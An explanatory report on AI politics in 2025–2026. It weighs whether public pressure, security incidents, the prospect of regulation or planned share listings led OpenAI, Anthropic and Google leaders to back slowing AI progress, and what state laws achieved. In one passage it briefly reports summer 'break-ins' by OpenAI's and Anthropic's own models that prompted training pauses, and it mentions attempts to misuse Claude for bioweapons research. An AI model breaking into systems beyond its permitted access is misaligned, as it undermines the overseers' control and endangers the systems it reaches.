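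Customers have had quicker results. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon hours after the government had turned against Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use. A boycott called QuitGPT spread online. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day. Within days, OpenAI added language against domestic surveillance to the contract, and Altman said the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Employees and legal experts had also criticised the contract, so the change can't be credited to the boycott alone. OpenAI kept the contract, and a one-day jump in uninstalls doesn't show how many customers left for good.

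Pressure worked best on OpenAI when officials with legal power joined in. In May 2025, the company abandoned a plan to remove its business from the control of its non-profit parent. Former employees, charities and prominent researchers had campaigned against the plan. OpenAI said it changed course after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have gone to court to stop it. This explanation supports a link between the officials' involvement and the company's decision, but we can't tell whether OpenAI would have listened to the campaigners alone.

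### Why company heads changed their tone

Public pressure is one possible explanation for why the heads of four leading developers publicly supported slower progress in September 2026. The other possible explanations are the summer's security incidents, the prospect of regulation, and Anthropic and OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

The incidents fit the timing best. OpenAI paused some training in August, after the break-ins by its own models and Anthropic's, and weeks before Amodei's essay. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. The companies therefore had alarming new evidence and had started to act on it before the public debate peaked. Martin adds that Anthropic had just reported attempts to use Claude for research that could help build biological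 weapons.

Public opinion explains the sudden change less well, because many Americans were already worried in 2023, when Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown. But worry grew in 2026, partly because of the same incidents, so the two explanations overlap. A company head who wanted to slow down might also have found it easier to say so once many voters and employees agreed.

The executives may have asked for common standards because they expected strict rules and wanted to help write them. But federal regulation still looked unlikely in September, when Trump opposed new limits and Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill" reach the House floor. Executives could have been preparing for a Democratic Congress, but that would explain the timing only if they had become much more confident that month that Democrats would win.

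The share listings are the weakest explanation for a call to slow down. Investors usually want growth, and AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a sales pitch. Hassabis agreed with Amodei even though Google had already been public for two decades. In July, he had also proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. Listings might still have affected how openly Anthropic described its risks, since a company that hides a known danger from investors can face lawsuits.

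The record suggests that the incidents changed what the executives believed, and that pressure from employees and the public affected when and how forcefully they spoke. The executives' private messages from August and September would be a much better guide to their motives than their essays, and congressional investigators may eventually obtain some of them.

### The case that pressure achieved little

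Sceptics can point out that no American law limits how capable an AI model may become or how fast a company may develop the next one. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, but Congress has neither passed such rules nor required a pause. The state laws mainly require frontier developers to publish plans and report accidents. The leading developers had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish such plans, so the laws partly enforce existing commitments.

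The successes also support the sceptic. Pressure worked when it asked companies for a small concession, such as a clause in a contract, or when powerful people already wanted the same thing, as the governors did in 2025. When a bill threatened to restrict the companies' main business, they got it vetoed or its strictest parts removed. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one, since a federal bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president can still veto it. Public pressure had the same advantage when it tried to block pre-emption and data centres.

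Company conduct gives more reason to doubt that public pressure has worked. The most important pauses of 2026 followed failures inside the companies, and all the leading developers released new models that autumn. If nobody had protested, signed a letter or voted on a data centre, frontier AI might well have been about as advanced in early December as it was.

This argument is convincing about the pace of AI but overstated about the law. If the original 2025 ban had passed, states could not have enforced AI laws until 2035. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been blocked before their governors could sign them, and developers would have had no reason to accept audits in exchange for pre-emption in 2026. Blackburn kept both the state laws and that exchange possible when she abandoned her deal with Cruz, at a time when governors, attorneys general and bereaved parents were asking her party to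 drop the ban.
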